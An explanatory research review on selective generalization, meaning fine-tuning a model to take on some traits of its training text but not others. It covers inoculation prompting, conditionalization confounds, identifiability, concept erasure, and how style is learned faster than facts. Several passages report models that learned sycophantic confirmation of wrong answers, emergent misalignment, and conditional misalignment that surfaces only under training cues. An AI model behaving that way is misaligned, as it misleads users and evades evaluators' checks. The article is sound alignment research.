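# Can training on a text transfer some of its properties but not others?

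## What it means to learn one property of a text and not another

Selective generalization is the attempt to train a language model on a text so that the model learns some of the text's properties but not others. For example, the answers on a medical forum contain facts about drugs, but they also have a language, a tone, a usual length, a degree of caution and whatever prejudices their writers had. A developer who trains a model on these answers wants it to learn only some of these properties, but ordinary training has no setting for choosing which ones the model learns.

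Commercial models can have behaviors that their developers didn't intend. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to look for them. They found, for instance, that when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Developers assemble training data from separate chunks and intend each chunk to teach one behavior, but a chunk can also have accidental regularities. If the prompts in a coding dataset happen to use formal vocabulary, the model may learn to treat formal vocabulary as a request for code. Murray and colleagues could trace failures to data only in Tülu 3, whose developers published its training set, so for the commercial models this explanation is an inference, though a reasonable one.

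### A running example

Nobody can list all the properties of a natural text, let alone measure them, so researchers mostly work with artificial cases. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) built a very simple one in *Inoculation Prompting* from GSM8K, a collection of short arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite every solution in Spanish and in capital letters, and left the questions in English. The rewritten answer about Natalia begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ". A model then graded the rewritten answers for correctness from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded those that scored below 90.

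They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this set, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, chosen dataset. The model should learn from these examples to write in capitals but still answer English questions in English. The test used 100 random prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations unrelated to word problems. GPT-4o gave each response two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much it was in Spanish and one for how much it was in capitals. A property counted as present if its score was above 50.

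Ordinary fine-tuning on this set teaches the model both properties, so it answers UltraChat prompts in capitalized Spanish. The trainer wants capitalized English, which appears in none of the training answers. Tan and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the Spanish and dropping the capitals. This helps distinguish a trait that a method has suppressed from one that is simply hard to learn.

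A trait is any property of training text that a model can come to show in its own output, such as a language, tone, belief, skill, or disposition. The desired trait is the one the trainer wants the model to acquire (here, the capitals). The undesired trait is one in the same data that the trainer does not want (here, the Spanish, a harmless stand-in for worse traits, used because it is easy to measure). Selective generalization succeeds when the model shows the desired trait but not the undesired one on new kinds of prompt.

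In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) used the term more narrowly, to mean improving a model's capabilities broadly without making it broadly misaligned, though they said it could extend to any "axes" along which a model extrapolates. In one of their experiments, a model learned an undesired trait that no single training example showed. They fine-tuned Gemma, a small Google model, on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some of these, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model got better at arithmetic but also began to confirm wrong answers.

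### How one token changes the weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the tokens of the training text become more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective for fine-tuning as

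maximize Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the answer, and the sum runs over all positions and all examples. The earlier answer tokens y₁ … yₜ₋₁ come from the dataset even where the model would have written something else, a practice that *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes under its usual name, teacher forcing. This has a consequence for the running example. After "NATALIA VENDIÓ" the context is already in Spanish and in capitals, and a competent model expects more of the same. Most of what is new to the model about language and case therefore sits in the first few tokens of each answer.

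In a simplified example, four words share all the probability for the token after "NATALIA": "sold" has 0.90, "SOLD" 0.04, "vendió" 0.05 and "VENDIÓ" 0.01. The dataset has "VENDIÓ". The error signal is the target (1 for the right token, 0 for the others) minus the prediction, so it is +0.99 for "VENDIÓ", −0.90 for "sold", −0.05 for "vendió" and −0.04 for "SOLD". The model gives each word a score, which it then converts into a probability, and training raises the scores of words with a positive signal and lowers the others. The signal has no separate part for Spanish or for capitals. A trainer who wants only the capitals would want "SOLD", but the signal treats it as a mistake and lowers its score. The probabilities of "SOLD" and "vendió" can still rise at first, because the score of "sold" falls much more and the probabilities must add up to 1.

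The error then travels back through the layers of the network, and each weight moves a little in the direction that makes the right token more likely. The size of the step is the learning rate, η. Since the same weights serve all text, the step changes other predictions too. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, start from the standard approximation for this side effect. If the model takes one step on token u, the log-probability of some other token o, in some other context, changes by about

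Δ ≈ η · ⟨∇ log P(o), ∇ log P(u)⟩

Each ∇ is the list of weight changes that would make that token more likely, and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Learning one token makes the other more likely if the two lists are similar, and less likely if they are opposite. This is how learning an answer about clips can change an answer about gardening.

Ren and colleagues split this product into two channels. In one, the influence depends on whether the two error signals involve the same tokens. The other runs through the model's last matrix, which turns its internal state into token scores and links different tokens. They tested the split on English exam questions and their translations into four languages, using predicted influence to match each question with its counterparts. Accuracy on one set of questions was 49% with the same-token channel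 alone and 63% with both channels. So influence does reach text with few tokens in common, as it would have to for a habit to transfer between subjects or languages. The formula holds for a single small step, though, and real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands.

The model learns very little from a token it already expects, because the error signal is small. If it gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the error on that token is only 0.01, and the weights hardly change.

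### Stages of training and kinds of test

Developers first pretrain a model on a vast general body of text, then fine-tune it on much smaller sets. Some add a stage between the two, called midtraining. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) use this stage to prepare a model for the data that comes after. All the stages can use the same rule for updating the weights. GPT-4.1 already learned to write Spanish, use capital letters and do arithmetic in pretraining, so fine-tuning in the running example changes its tendency to do these things unasked.

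Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, the method of Hu and colleagues, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₀, the layer with LoRA computes

h = W₀x + BAx

where x is now the layer's input. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it limits how many independent directions the change can have. In GPT-3, where d and k can both be 12,288, such a matrix has about 151 million entries, while an addition of rank 4 has about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and anyone who later subtracts BA gets the original model back.

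In use, a model usually works under a system prompt, an instruction before the conversation that sets how it should behave, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The system prompt is part of the context, so every probability in the answer can depend on it. A test prompt is out-of-distribution if it is of a kind that did not occur in the training data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompts by subject, so cooking is out of domain for its model trained on medical questions. But a prompt on a new subject can still share its form with the training data, so a cooking question under the same system prompt is closer to that data than its subject suggests.

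### Two ways to succeed falsely

How well did a method remove the Spanish? Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, put a number on it, the suppression strength:

(U_plain − U_method) / (U_plain − U_before)

Here U is the rate of the undesired trait on out-of-distribution prompts, measured before fine-tuning, after plain fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with the method. If plain fine-tuning raises the rate of unrequested Spanish from 0% to 90% and a method limits it to 9%, the suppression strength is 0.9.

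A learning rate of zero scores a perfect 1. The model stays as it was, and U_method equals U_before. Riché and colleagues use this absurd case to warn of a confound that is harder to spot in practice, namely that anything which weakens learning as a whole also weakens the undesired trait. Mukherjee and colleagues show how easily this happens. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often the same behavior appeared in other subjects, while varying the learning rate, the length of training, the weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) and other settings. After a transformation of both rates by the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, the results fell close to a straight line:

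Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

If the slope β is 0.6 and the intercept α is −0.5, for example, a rate of 90% inside the training subject corresponds to 61% outside, and 50% inside corresponds to 31% outside. Changing the usual training settings mostly moved a model along this line. A trainer who halves the spillover by lowering the learning rate has therefore probably taught the model less of everything. Only comparing models with equal rates inside the training subject would show otherwise.

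Learning can also stop when the prompt used in training already elicits everything that the answers demonstrate, as in experiments that Riché and Warncke (2026) point to in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. In the running example, this prompt would be an instruction to reply in capitalized Spanish. The model then assigns a high probability to each token, so the errors are close to zero and it learns neither trait.

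The other false success is a method that confines whatever the model learns to the training subject. In the running example, such a model would answer arithmetic problems in Spanish, in capital letters, but answer UltraChat prompts in ordinary English. Checking for capitals on UltraChat would reveal that they did not transfer there either. A tester who checked for capitals only on arithmetic problems would wrongly conclude that the method had fully worked.

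Riché and colleagues argue that some experimental designs lead to this mistake. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. If an experiment treats the bad medical advice as the desired trait and the wider misbehavior as the undesired one, any method that blocks all generalization will look good. One such method, called a KL penalty after the measure of difference it uses, penalizes the model for departing from its original output on a separate set of prompts. Azarbal and colleagues found in an experiment of this design that the KL penalty did better than more sophisticated methods. In the nine setups of Riché and colleagues, where both traits would spread without intervention, it did worst overall among the existing methods they compared. One would expect this reversal from the difference in design, but the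 two groups also used different models and data, which may explain part of it.

Azarbal and colleagues' design is defensible because some behaviors are useful in one context and harmful outside it. But confining a behavior to one context is easier than separating two traits that both spread. To separate them, a method must keep the desired trait about as frequent on out-of-distribution prompts as it is after plain fine-tuning, and the undesired trait about as rare on such prompts as it was before fine-tuning.

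### Three outcomes behind one test result

Suppose a method passes both, and the model answers UltraChat prompts in capitalized English. The model may never have learned the tendency to answer in Spanish. If so, no prompt produces more unrequested Spanish than it would have before fine-tuning.

The model may also have learned the tendency together with a condition, so that it answers in Spanish when the prompt resembles the training prompts and in English otherwise. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization, which they define as a pattern eliciting a trait substantially more strongly, after fine-tuning, than a diverse set of prompts without the pattern does. Almost anything constant in the training prompts can become such a pattern, including a system prompt on an irrelevant subject. This is a problem for any method that adds a fixed sentence during training and omits it at test time,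 because omitting it changes the context. In a few of Riché and Warncke's experiments, irrelevant sentences (one was about honey) produced much of the suppression that relevant ones did, so they recommend training another model with an irrelevant sentence as a control. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where the trait is harmful behavior, in which models behave well on standard questions and badly once the prompt contains a cue from the training data.

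The tendency may also have been in weights that the trainer later removed. LoRA makes this possible because a layer can carry two additions at once, W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Riché and colleagues train the first addition on the undesired trait alone, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train the second on the mixed data. They then delete the first and release the model with the second. The released model lacks the undesired trait under every prompt, provided that the second addition did not pick up some of it too.

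The UltraChat scores are the same in all three cases. A tester can look for a condition by varying the system prompt and reintroducing features of the training data. A single prompt that brings back the Spanish shows that the model still has the tendency. If none does, the model may not have the tendency, or the tester may not have tried the right cue.

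## When data can and cannot tell two properties apart

The training set of Tan and colleagues contains only arithmetic questions, so it doesn't show a model how to answer a question about gardening. A model could fit the set perfectly and then answer the gardening question in capitalized Spanish, with only the capitals, or with neither trait. Adding more word problems with answers in capitalized Spanish would not rule out any of these. In statistical terms, the trait that should carry over is not identifiable from this kind of data. Something is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, apart from differences that do not matter, such as the order in which the factors are listed.

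### Two features that always occur together

The model still has to do something with the gardening question. A much smaller model makes it easy to see how training settles what the data leave open. It has two input features and a weight for each. In every training example the first feature has size 1, the second has size 3, and the target is 2. The model predicts

w₁ · 1 + w₂ · 3

so any pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 2 fits perfectly. The pair (2, 0) gives all the credit to the first feature, and (0, ⅔) gives it all to the second.

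Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times the size of that weight's feature, so w₂ always moves three times as far as w₁. If both start at zero, they stay in the ratio 1 to 3, and the error disappears at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.6. The first feature then contributes 0.2 to the prediction and the second contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The second contribution is nine times the first because a feature's size affects both how far its weight moves and how much that weight adds to the prediction. If the features later occur separately, the model responds strongly to the second and hardly at all to the first. This split came from the sizes of the features, since no training example favored it over the other splits that fit.

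The general rule appears in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024). When a linear model has more weights than examples, gradient descent from zero, with small enough steps, reaches the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Each row of X is one example and y lists the targets. Here this gives (1, 3) × 2/10.

*On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) explains that the starting point also matters in this kind of problem. If the weights start at (1, 0), the model already predicts 1 and only has to make up the other half. The weights end at (1.1, 0.3), and the contributions are 1.1 and 0.9. Fine-tuning always starts from the pretrained weights rather than from zero.

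If a second example contains the first feature alone, with a target of 0, then only (0, ⅔) fits both examples, whatever the sizes and the starting point.

### How pretraining breaks the tie

No single number measures the size of "Spanish" or "capitals" in a language model, but size roughly corresponds to how readily the pretrained model already represents a property and how strongly its output responds to it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretraining determines which of two properties a model uses when the training data fit both. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a", so the classifier could use either the grammar or the word order. The researchers then tested it on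 sentences in which the two cues disagreed.

The versions differed in the amount of pretraining text, from one million words to about 30 billion. Even those with little pretraining could learn the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the class, but they tended to use the superficial cue when both did. Only the version pretrained on 30 billion words favored grammar with some regularity. All versions were trained on the same ambiguous labels, so this difference must have come from pretraining. The researchers also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with ones that supported only the grammatical rule. Versions with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to adopt that rule.

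GPT-3 also had biases of this kind when it learned from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. According to *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), it was strongly biased toward using sentiment rather than punctuation when both predicted the label. Adding an instruction could shift such biases, but strong ones were hard to overcome.

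In deep networks, a feature's scale can matter even when the data favor one answer. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data with two partly correlated features. One predicted the class correctly 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the second was 64 times as large. Networks relied on the larger feature more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. That is compatible with the example above, because a linear model has a single best set of weights only when the features are not perfectly correlated. The result for deep networks means that a few examples showing one trait without the other may not be enough to overcome a strong prior preference.

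### The impossibility theorem

Researchers who study disentanglement ask whether a model can discover the separate factors behind its data without being told what they are. For images, the factors might be an object's shape, color and position. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its numbers.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised learning cannot, in general, separate the factors that generate the data. They showed that if two or more independent, continuous factors z generate the data, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

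Two factors are enough to see why. Let a and b be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2

A scatter plot of a and b is a round cloud. Replacing a and b with u and v rotates the cloud by 45 degrees without changing its shape, so u and v are also independent and standard normal. If a is a text's formality and b is its length, the writer may have chosen those two properties or the blends u and v, and either choice produces the same texts with the same frequencies. A representation that separates a from b mixes u with v, and a learner that sees only the texts cannot determine which pair the writer chose. For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each factor to a normal one, rotates the cloud, and converts back.

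This failure is more surprising than the one in the running example, where Spanish and capitals always occur together, because here the factors vary freely and the data are unlimited.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods that were supposed to disentangle without labels. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength of regularization together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers could not find a way to pick out the good models without labels. Settings chosen by their score on one dataset and measure matched or beat randomly chosen settings on others only 54.9% of the time.

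The theorem is about a learner that has only the raw data and assumes nothing about how the data arose. Locatello and colleagues pointed out that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit. Their proof covers only independent factors, though they expected the result to extend to others. It also concerns the form of a representation, whereas selective generalization concerns what a model does on new prompts. A trainer who knows that the Spanish is unwanted, and can recognize Spanish, has information that the theorem's learner lacks. The theorem is therefore no reason to think selective generalization impossible, but when a method succeeds, it makes sense to ask where the extra information came from.

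### Labels, pairs and interventions

Labels are the most direct way to tell two properties apart. If someone labels each text by language and by case, and the texts include English in capitals and Spanish in lower case, a classifier can learn the two properties separately. Weaker information can also work. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) mentions results in which a time stamp, or a record of the environment an observation came from, makes the factors identifiable, provided that they are independent given that information.

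Their own result uses pairs, each made up of an observation and an altered copy. They call whatever always stays the same within a pair "content" and whatever may change "style". What counts as content therefore depends on the choice of pairs. If the pairs kept the capitals and changed the language, the capitals would be content. The learner looks for a representation whose first few numbers agree within every pair. These numbers can depend only on content, because some change of style would alter any number that depended on style. Constants would also agree within every pair, so the learner must also preserve as much information as possible. The theorem assumes that a smooth, reversible process generates the data, that the number of content variables is set correctly, and that every style variable has some chance of changing. The learner then identifies the content as a block, without separating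 the factors inside it.

In simulations, the learned representation predicted the true content almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Its R² for style was 0.07 when style was independent of content, and 0.80 when content partly caused style. So even a representation that perfectly separates content from style can be used to predict much of the style if the two are correlated. For example, a representation of a text's legal content would still predict much of its formality.

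von Kügelgen and colleagues also interpret the altered copy as the result of an intervention, meaning what the observation would have been if someone had changed its style and nothing else. This is hard to arrange in practice. On rendered images of objects, distorting the colors was supposed to leave the object's class as content, but a classifier could recover the class from the representation only poorly. Distorting the colors and also taking small crops made the class fully recoverable. For text, a language model can write such pairs, though a trainer who can produce the English version of every answer could simply train on that version.

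### Identifiability results for language models

More recently, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, studied which concepts one can identify inside a trained language model. They also use pairs, but theirs may differ in several unknown ways at once, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". They take the difference between the model's activations for the two texts and explain it with as few concept changes as possible. Under their assumptions, this recovers the individual concepts, except for their order and scale. As in the two-feature example, the method cannot tell apart two concepts that change together in every pair.

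The proof assumes that activations encode concepts linearly. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this, deriving that next-token prediction leads to representations that are approximately linear mixtures of the log-probabilities of concepts given the context.

Other results concern how far a model's outputs determine its internal representations. If two models' probabilities match exactly for every token in every context, their last-layer representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided those representations are varied enough. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends a weaker form of this result to earlier layers. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities are not enough. They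 constructed pairs of models whose outputs become arbitrarily similar while their representations stay far apart. Both models grow almost certain of the same tokens, and they differ only in the small remaining probabilities, which barely affect how similar the outputs are. They also found dissimilar representations in real image classifiers with similar accuracy. Fine-tuned models with the same test scores may also have dissimilar representations.

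Steering vectors are ambiguous in a similar way. A steering vector is a direction that shifts a model's behavior towards a trait when someone adds it to the residual stream, the running internal state that the model's layers read from and write to. According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), infinitely many vectors have the same effect, at least to a first approximation, because one can add to a steering vector any direction that doesn't affect the later layers. A vector that makes a model answer in Spanish is therefore not necessarily the direction that fine-tuning used.

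All these results are about reading or steering a finished model. They do not predict which traits fine-tuning will spread to new prompts.

### Erasing a concept from a representation

If a trainer can label a concept, it may seem easiest to let the model learn everything and then remove the concept from its activations. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues worked out how to do this for linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of the activations. They proved that no such classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (the usual kind), exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. The smallest edit that achieves this is

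r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is the activation and μ its average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Two groups of texts can have the same average activations and still be easy to tell apart. For example, after erasure, one activation might always be 0 for English texts, but +1 for three quarters of Spanish texts and −3 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds, yet the rule "anything but 0 is Spanish" is always right. Even without that rule, a random Spanish text has a higher activation than a random English one 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out this limit of the guarantee. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could in principle use the remaining information.

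Training can also restore part of what the edit removed. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations that BERT, an older language model, forms of short biographies. Before the erasure, a classifier that predicted people's professions from these representations recognized men's and women's professions at different rates, with a typical gap of 0.198. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158.

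Erasing a concept also differs from never having learned a tendency. A model that never learned to answer in Spanish unasked can still read Spanish, translate it, and write it on request. Erasing Spanish from the activations could damage all of these abilities. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions had no visible effect. Erasure also leaves the weights behind a tendency unchanged, so the tendency returns when the eraser is removed. Belrose and colleagues suggested using erasure during training, but they had not tested whether a model would then encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

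The eraser also needs data to learn what to remove. If a trainer fits it on capitalized Spanish and ordinary English, the language and case labels are identical, so the eraser removes every linear trace of both. A newer method, SPLINCE, erases one concept while preserving the representation's covariance with another label, but it could not do so here because both labels have the same covariance with the representation. The trainer would need texts in which language and case vary separately.

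### Style and content in text

Researchers on text style transfer faced this problem in practice in the late 2010s. They wanted a model to turn a negative restaurant review into a positive one without changing the rest of its content. Usually, an encoder turned the review into a list of numbers, and a decoder wrote a new review from those numbers and the desired sentiment. To keep the old sentiment out of the numbers, researchers trained a second network, the discriminator, to guess the old sentiment from the numbers, and trained the encoder to make the discriminator fail.

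Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, checked whether this worked. With a strong penalty, the discriminator's accuracy fell to 52.75%, little better than chance. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished encoder's output, recovered the sentiment 86.1% of the time. The output still contained the sentiment information, in a form the original discriminator could not detect.

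They then built a model with no such penalty. It rewrote a review with a different sentiment and learned to reconstruct the original from the rewrite. Human judges preferred its reviews to those of a leading earlier system in 54.4% of comparisons and preferred the earlier system's in 20.8%. Adding the discriminator back made the model preserve less of the original text and did not improve its control of sentiment. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Revision in Continuous Space*, also got good results without explicitly separating style from content. A survey, *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), records the view that this separation is both difficult and unnecessary.

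These models were small by present standards, and it is doubtful whether sentiment counts as style. When Subramanian and colleagues' system rewrote a relaxed post as an annoyed one, it also changed an evening by the Christmas tree to an evening by the computer. Still, their model could control a property of its output without removing that property from its internal state, because the decoder learned to override it. A fine-tuned model could avoid Spanish on new prompts in the same way.

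## Which properties ordinary fine-tuning picks up first: style, facts and skills

Ordinary fine-tuning transfers some properties of a text faster than others, even when nobody tries to separate them. A model trained on medical abstracts soon picks up their style but takes much longer to learn the medicine they contain.

### Measuring topic, style and facts separately

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured this difference by treating the probability of a text as a product of three factors:

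p(text) ≈ p(topic) · p(facts | topic) · p(style | topic)

This assumes that facts and style are independent once the topic is fixed. If two texts share a topic and facts but differ in style, dividing one text's probability by the other's cancels the shared factors and leaves the ratio of the two styles' probabilities.

To get such pairs, Zhang and Wu took 1,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and had ChatGPT rewrite each one several times, changing one factor each time. One rewrite kept the structure of the passage but changed the topic to a field such as finance or art. Another replaced the biomedical terms with random ones, which made the facts false. Two more kept the content but changed the style, one to casual prose and the other to rap. Human annotators judged at least 93% of the sampled PubMed rewrites fully successful.

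The logarithm of each ratio is the difference between the model's average losses on the two versions, where the loss is the negative log-probability per token. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 13B had an average loss of about 1.73 on the original abstracts, 1.82 on the casual versions and 2.23 on the versions with false facts. So it already preferred the academic style by 0.09 per token and the true facts by 0.50. How quickly fine-tuning changes each preference shows how fast the model learns that factor.

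Zhang and Wu fine-tuned three models on up to a million abstracts. The models' preferences for biomedical topics and academic style grew quickly, while their preference for true facts grew slowly. Topic and style accounted for most of the fall in loss on PubMed and most of the rise in loss on general web text. The models did learn some medicine. After a million abstracts, LLaMA 2 7B answered 54.4% of professional medicine questions correctly, up from 51.8%.

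The small share of facts in the total is partly a product of the measure, because style affects nearly every sentence and a fact may occupy only a few tokens. The conditions under which the model learned each factor are better evidence that style and facts differ:

- **Position.** The topic and style preferences were strongest in about the first ten tokens of a document, and 1,000 to 10,000 documents were enough to teach them. The model learned facts about equally at all positions.
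- **Capacity.** LoRA taught topic and style about as well as full fine-tuning when it trained only 0.02% as many parameters as the model has. With large training sets, it taught far fewer of the facts.
- **Learning rate.** A higher learning rate strengthened the topic and style preferences but not the factual one. It also did more damage to general ability. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, LLaMA 2 7B fell from 46.6% to 42.1% at the highest rate and only to 46.5% at the lowest.

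The first result should also hold in the running example, where the model would learn the Spanish and the capitals mainly from the first few tokens. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a related effect, found by comparing a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. When the researchers added the difference to the activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content.

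Zhang and Wu proposed, but did not test, two ways to use these differences. A trainer could ignore the loss on the first few tokens, or let a small low-rank addition learn the style and then subtract it from the fully fine-tuned model. Ignoring the early loss would leave the weaker style preference that also builds up in later tokens. Subtraction would only work if the small addition learned few facts, which seems plausible given the capacity result.

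The order was the same for court opinions and for reviews of car products, although the reviews varied more in style and the model learned less of it. The boundary between the factors is not always clear, since technical vocabulary, for example, belongs to both style and content.

### How a model learns a fact

To see why facts take so long to learn, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025, *How do language models learn facts?*) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on sentence templates that had not been used for that person in training, so reproducing a memorized sentence was not enough.

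The models first learned how often each attribute value occurred in the population. Performance then plateaued at the level possible from knowing these frequencies but nothing about any individual. The plateau lasted longer when there were more people. During it, the models developed patterns of attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) that carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer is needed. They learned facts about particular people only after that. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, it learned without a plateau.

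A trained model already has these attention patterns, but teaching it about new people was still difficult. In the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new biographies, performance on the old ones collapsed, and the model learned almost nothing about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial collapse. The attention patterns barely changed, and a tiny network without attention reproduced the main effects, so the damage probably happens in the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge. These models had only 44 million parameters outside their embeddings and were trained only on biographies, so a large model may lose much less.

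A model can also learn a fact in a form that it can hardly use. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. One training text stated each fact directly in ten different wordings. Another assigned a color to each of several cities, then identified Andoria's capital only by its color. Models trained on the direct text gave "Copperton" a high probability both after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". They had learned mainly that the words occur together. In models trained on the indirect text, the negation clearly changed the probability of "Copperton".

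After training on either text, LLaMA 3 8B answered simple questions about the facts perfectly. On questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, it scored 38.8% after the direct text and 92.5% after the indirect one. The indirect text works because it also mentions other cities alongside Andoria, so co-occurrence doesn't predict the answer, whereas in the direct text it always does.

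*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3, a newer family of models. One invented fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training on repeated statements of such a fact, a model could often state it but not apply it, for example to decide whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. Scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted any answer that contained the fact than when they required the right conclusion. With 24 varied examples per fact, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Training on varied questions that required only recalling or rephrasing the fact helped almost as much.

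The researchers then taught a model twenty facts one after another. At the end, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts after training on repeated statements, and 46% after training on varied examples. A separate experiment showed that recall of an earlier fact depended on how they taught the later facts and hardly at all on how they had taught the earlier one. Even when a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given a statement of that fact, so a failed question is weak evidence that the fact is gone.

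### Why new facts raise hallucination

Models learn examples containing new facts much more slowly than examples that agree with what they already know, according to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Their rate of false answers to other questions rises roughly linearly with the number of new-fact examples they eventually learn.

One explanation is that the model learns to guess. Training it on answers that contain something it doesn't know rewards it for answering confidently without knowledge, and it may then do the same elsewhere. Another is that learning new facts damages its knowledge of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the same question correctly.

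Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it already knew. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. Once it began to learn the new facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points. It did not fall when the researchers left the new facts out of training.

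They then invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the model were only learning to guess, both kinds of name should reduce accuracy on the test facts equally. After a million invented facts, the blended names had reduced it by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. Names that mixed the two kinds reduced it by an intermediate amount.

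Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. When the model learns a new fact, the score of an answer y for an old subject changes by about

η · ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and k_new and k_old are the internal representations of the new and old subjects. Each u is the output direction of an answer, and ū is the average of these directions, weighted by the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly. This is how the side effect of a training step described earlier affects stored facts.

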